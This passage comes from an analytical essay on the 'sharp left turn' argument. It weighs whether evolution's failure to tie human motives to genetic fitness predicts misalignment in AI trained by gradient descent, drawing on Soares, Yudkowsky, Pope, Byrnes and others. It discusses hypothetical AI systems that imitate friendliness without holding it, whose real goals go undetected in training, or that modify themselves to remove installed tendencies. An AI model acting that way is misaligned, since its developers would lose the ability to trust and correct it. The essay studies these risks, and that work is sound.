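Soares doesn't defend the claim about repair separately, but it affects how much hope there is of correcting an AI. The two solutions he sees are to keep a system aligned while its abilities jump or to align it afterwards. If selection had many chances to bring human motives back into line and failed, aligning an AI afterwards looks harder.

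Few people in the debate dispute the claim about abilities. Pope (2023) roughly estimates how much faster culture changes than genes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a critique of the analogy. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn passes into culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The cause of the jump is less certain. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay on the dispute, Jan Kulveit replied to this kind of account that researchers disagree about whether language, accurate imitation or new social structures mattered most.

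### Whether human motives came apart from fitness

Contraception is the usual example of the gap, but Discover magazine lists adoption of unrelated children, vows of celibacy and pornography as further evidence that people do not strive to spread their genes.

Jacob Cannell thinks evolution succeeded anyway. In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he proposes measuring success by the number of copies of the genes that define humans. On that measure our species has done extremely well, with about 8 billion people alive compared with a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), attributes a broader version of this view to Cannell and Katja Grace, which is that people still have children, most still want them, and their descendants may one day spread through the universe.

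One problem with this reply is that selection compares alleles within a population. If everyone has twice as many surviving children, the population doubles but no allele becomes more common. Population growth therefore doesn't show that people's motives lead them to maximise their own fitness.

The growth also came largely from better food production and medicine, which are matters of ability, so it is weak evidence of how motives work now that people can choose how many children to have. If women average 1.5 children and a population needs 2.1 to replace itself, each generation is about 29% smaller than the last. Ten such generations would reduce 8 billion people to fewer than 300 million. Nobody can know whether fertility would stay that low for so long, but a population can be large today even if people's motives no longer sustain it.

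Byrnes argues that if people wanted inclusive fitness for its own sake, men would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Hardly any do, although a successful donor can have dozens of children without raising any of them.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares answers the claim that humans are a success. He argues that people regularly sacrifice fitness for other things. He also makes a separate, more controversial claim that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. For example, a couple might value children but have two when they could raise eight, using three-quarters of that capacity for something else. An AI that cared about people to the same degree might leave them very little. That worry is reasonable, but we can't infer from human family sizes how much an AI would leave.

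Kaj Sotala argues in his 2023 essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that fitness was never a target. In his view, selection favours particular traits in particular conditions, and biologists use fitness to measure how strongly it favours them. It may favour thick fur in a cold climate and thin fur in a warm one. Applying this to humans, Byrnes explains that people still like sweet food, eat when hungry and want sex, so the drives that selection favoured are still working.

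Sotala is right about the biology, but the analogy can still hold, because it needs only drives that used to produce many surviving children and now produce fewer. His point does change what the gap consists of, since people never had the goal of maximising their fitness and only the results of pursuing their actual goals changed.

### Adjusting drives and installing a goal

Selection could close such a gap in two ways. It could adjust the strength of existing drives, for example by making people want children more or food less. Or it could install fitness as a goal, so that people ate, worked and married only to the extent that they expected this to increase their inclusive fitness.

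Selection can easily adjust the strength of a drive. People already differ in how strongly they want things, some of those differences are genetic, and a slightly stronger or weaker drive can give a slight advantage.

Installing fitness as a goal is much harder. People can't pursue something they have no concept of, and biologists defined inclusive fitness only in 1964, about two generations ago. There is also no obvious series of small steps towards having fitness as a goal. An allele that makes people want children a little more strengthens one drive among many, but doesn't bring them closer to calculating how every choice affects their descendants.

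Aiming at genetic fitness might not even have been useful. Someone who had to work out how each meal or quarrel would affect their great-grandchildren would often get it wrong, while hunger and anger prompt quick responses that used to be good enough. The absence of people who aim at fitness is weak evidence about how well selection can repair motives, because selection has had almost no opportunity to produce such people and they may have had no advantage.

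This distinction limits how far the genetic evidence can count against either side. The alleles that make alcohol unpleasant, and any recent strengthening of the wish for children, would be adjustments to existing drives. Soares is mostly concerned with the missing goal. He observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but don't want to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness. Evidence that selection adjusts drives wouldn't refute him. But if selection never had a realistic way of producing the missing goal, its absence doesn't show that correction fails.

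Adjustments might be enough for an AI that met only situations like those in its training, but they tend to be local, like the genetic response to alcohol. Soares worries about an AI that can change the world enough to put itself in situations nobody trained it for, and local adjustments would be least reliable there.

People also adjust their own drives. Byrnes gives the examples of drugs that reduce hunger, stimulants that improve attention and hormonal birth control. These bring the body into line with what people want, which may take it further from what would increase their fitness. Culture can therefore change drives much faster than selection can, but in a direction that selection would not favour. An AI that could modify itself might likewise remove a tendency that its developers had deliberately installed.

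### How long selection had

Pope agrees that selection didn't close the gap, but he sees this as a difference between evolution and AI training. Natural selection is an outer process that shapes the genes, and learning in the brain is an inner process that runs throughout life. When a person learns to want something that lowers their fitness, selection doesn't correct them, because it acts only through how many descendants they leave.

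Pope argues that to recreate this arrangement, an AI developer would have to build an inner learner whose own training signal contained nothing about human goals, give it about a billion times as much computation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks no sensible developer would do this. His argument makes the human case less relevant to AI, but it doesn't show whether selection was unable to close the gap or just hadn't done so yet.

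Byrnes also finds evolution a poor analogy for AI training and replaces it with a story in which a designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high inclusive fitness, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of drives, including a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, astrology and birth control. Although she chose every drive, she could hardly have predicted what they would lead people to do.

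Byrnes assumes for his story that 5,000 generations are too few for appreciable evolution, so humans keep Ev's original design. This isn't true of real humans, in whom an allele with an advantage of only 0.1% per copy would rise from a frequency of 1% to about 60% in that time. Byrnes states the assumption openly and says that his story is not about evolution, so this is no objection to his conclusion about designers who go away. But the story isn't evidence that selection failed to repair human motives, because it rules out repair from the start.

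Real humans have had culture for much longer than Ev was away. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or more than 10,000 generations, and its ancestors made tools long before that. Throughout this time, selection acted on people who lived among customs, tools and learned rules. If the hypotheses about norm psychology or self-domestication are right, this selection changed their social motives a great deal. The drives people had when birth control arrived were therefore already partly a product of selection in cultural conditions.

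Whether selection has repaired a particular gap depends on how long that gap has existed:

| Cultural change | Generations since it began | Evidence of a genetic response |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | About 360 | The body-fat score fell; nobody knows whether appetite changed |
| Brewing | About 320 | An allele that can make drinking unpleasant spread, especially in East Asia |
| Tobacco in Europe | About 17 | None that smoking could have caused on its own |
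| Widespread limits on family size | About 5 | Selection favours alleles linked to larger families; nobody knows whether the wish for children changed |

Only the two older changes have a plausible genetic response in behaviour, though its cause is uncertain in both cases. The change at the centre of the sharp-left-turn argument is the most recent, so selection has had little time to respond to it. Continued use of birth control is therefore not a sign that selection acted against it and failed.

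### Why the body seems to have changed more

The contrast between bodily traits and motives has at least three possible explanations, and each has different consequences for the argument.

One possible explanation is that, for most of the past 10,000 years, people with the old drives for sex, food and the respect of their neighbours still tended to raise children. Those motives may have served their own goals or each other's happiness poorly, but they did little to reduce reproduction. By contrast, if milk could kill people who were already starving, selection could act against the inability to digest it. If so, selection didn't repair the gap between motives and reproductive success for most of history only because the gap was small.

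The Danish twin data fit this explanation, since genes seem to have had little influence on women's family size until couples began to limit it. If the explanation is right, selection on motives should also have become stronger once birth control separated sex from reproduction.

However, some motives lowered fitness long before modern birth control. Suppose that for 1,400 years, or 50 generations, 2% of people joined celibate religious orders. An allele that made a person a tenth more likely to join would raise the chance from 2% to 2.2%, a fitness disadvantage of about 0.2%. Starting at 50%, its frequency would fall to about 47.5%. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, drift would typically move it by 2.5 percentage points in that time. Selection would have been reducing the tendency towards celibacy, but nobody could tell from the allele's frequency, because drift alone could have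 changed it as much. If monks and nuns helped their relatives to raise more children, selection against the allele would have been weaker still.

Another explanation is that selection did act on behaviour, but in steps too small to detect in any single allele. If selection favoured alleles because they affected a motive, it was repairing that motive to some extent, and the claim that no repair took place is false. The polygenic trends in the West Eurasian scan make this explanation more plausible but can't confirm it, because no one has shown that those trends involve a motive.

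The remaining explanation, that selection couldn't change motives at all, is the only one of the three that supports the stronger claim that selection *could not* repair the gap. The evidence is against this explanation. Selection can change any trait that is partly heritable and affects how many children people have. Heritability estimates for desired family size suggest that people differ genetically in something close to the relevant motive. Project Syndicate's *Human Change We Can Believe In* describes research based on centuries of church and health records, which found that selection still operates on people and that its effects can appear within a few generations. Animal breeding is also strong evidence that selection can change motives, since dogs descend from wolves but respond to people very differently.

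A weaker version of the same idea is more convincing. Selection may be able to change motives, but with difficulty, because a general drive has many effects. Conditions can also reverse before selection has changed much, as they did for the alleles linked to schooling. These obstacles make repair slow and uneven, but not impossible.

At the rough rates in the previous section, selection would take between 6 and 25 generations, or about 170 to 700 years, to change the wish for children by one standard deviation. Contraception, housing, work and religion would change many times in that period, so conditions would be different by the time selection had adapted people to them.

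The first explanation probably accounts for most of the contrast for reproductive motives, and the second may account for some of the rest. Both support the claim that selection was too slow, because a correction that takes centuries can't keep up with a culture that changes in decades. Neither supports the stronger claim that selection was incapable of correction. A defender of the sharp-left-turn argument can accept the weaker claim and lose little, as long as AI training has a similar delay.

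### Whether AI training is similar enough

Gradient descent, the method developers use to train most modern AI systems, probably doesn't have the same delay while training is under way. The system processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm calculates how a slight change to each of the system's internal numbers, called parameters, would have affected its score. The algorithm then adjusts all the parameters, of which a large system has billions or trillions, in the direction that improves the score. Training repeats this process many times.

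Natural selection works with far less information than gradient descent, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book. They estimate that selection on our ancestors could gain only a handful of bits per generation, all of which had to fit in about 3 billion DNA letters, or 750 megabytes. Gradient descent, they write, can encode more from a thousand batches than selection can in a thousand generations. It also modifies the system's mind directly, whereas selection changes genes that influence how a brain will grow.

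So even if the history of human motives were settled, it would apply only partly to AI training. Selection may have needed centuries to adjust a drive that gradient descent could change in an afternoon. Developers can also choose what to reward, which is why *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to a breeder's work. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can pick the gentlest puppies in every litter and doesn't have to wait for aggressive dogs to have fewer offspring.

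Pope also objects that each person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so a modern adult is more like a new training run on different data than an ancestral human moved to a new setting. On this view, modern behaviour doesn't show what happens when an already trained system meets unfamiliar conditions. This weakens the analogy but gives only limited reason to worry less about AI, because developers also train each new system on new data and with new methods. The human case suggests that the same underlying design can produce very different goals when the data change.

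Defenders of the argument have three main answers. The simplest is that the differences between natural selection and gradient descent don't affect the lesson. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about the dispute, the pessimist Doomimir grants these differences but still uses human evolution because it is the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced a general intelligence. A single case is some evidence, but it can't show which of its features were essential and which were accidents of biology.

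Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that the differences make good values less likely. Because selection had to work through a small genome, it favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking honest and friendly, and a simple way to achieve that was to make some of them really care about honesty and friendship. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate patterns, so it could produce a system that imitates a friend in every conversation without being one.

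*Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement to the book, adds that kindness depended on details of primate history. Our ancestors could use their own brains as models of other people's, which may be why we wince when someone else is hurt. An AI that learns to predict human text doesn't start with a brain like ours, so it can't take this shortcut. The supplement also points out that people differ widely in their values, which would be a bad sign for an engineer who wanted a reliable result.

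This answer supports their conclusion about AI by dropping part of the analogy. If the outcome depended on a small genome, primate brains and life in small groups, human evolution shows how values can depend on details, but not how far an AI's goals will move from its training. The argument about simple solutions is also speculative, since nobody knows how much genome size contributed to honesty, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that gradient descent still has some bias towards simpler solutions.

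The remaining answer is about what triggers a correction, and here the biological evidence helps the argument's defenders. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" against false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions. A goal that produces the right behaviour in every training case causes no such failure, even if it would produce terrible behaviour in other situations.

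Before birth control, people who wanted children and people who only wanted sex may have left similar numbers of descendants, so selection couldn't have favoured one motive over the other, however many generations passed. If the old drives went uncorrected because they still led people to reproduce, the human case illustrates how a faulty motive can go undetected, but it is poor evidence that motives resist correction.

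Greater speed doesn't solve this problem. Gradient descent could adjust a trillion parameters a million times and still leave a system's real goal unchanged, if that goal and the intended one earned the same score on every example. Developers are at a disadvantage in one way, because they have to rely on a score that may only approximate what they want, while selection acts on actual descendants. But unlike selection, developers can design tests in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour, and can try to examine the system's internal workings. Soares concedes that people, who can foresee such difficulties, have a better chance than natural selection did, though he isn't hopeful about the methods he has seen.

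Some critics expect good behaviour to extend well beyond training. According to Byrnes, Pope and Beren Millidge argue that knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Most people couldn't make a dangerous new plague, for example, but they know they don't want one. An AI that had learned human preferences could apply them to plans no human had thought of, and ask when it was unsure. Byrnes accepts that this would work if the AI were robustly motivated to follow those preferences. He doubts that the motivation would survive if the AI kept discovering new ideas and options without people checking each step.

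He therefore thinks supervision during use could matter a great deal, since Ev was absent for 100,000 years and developers needn't be. He finds testing before release less reassuring, because tests can't include the situations a system will later create for itself. Selection also continues to act on every generation of people, however slowly, whereas a finished AI system may receive no further correction unless its developers keep training it.

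*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes the word "slack" for how far a learner can go before the outer process corrects it. Selection left a lot of slack, because a lifetime of learning produced a single noisy result, the number of descendants. Training that scores every answer seems to leave much less, while an AI that chose its own data and changed its own way of learning could create more. Measuring slack would make the comparison between evolution and training more precise, but one commenter on the essay doubts that it would end the dispute. Critics such as Pope would concede if training turned out to leave a lot of slack, but finding only a little wouldn't reassure Soares and Yudkowsky, because they also doubt that people can and will use their chances to correct an AI.
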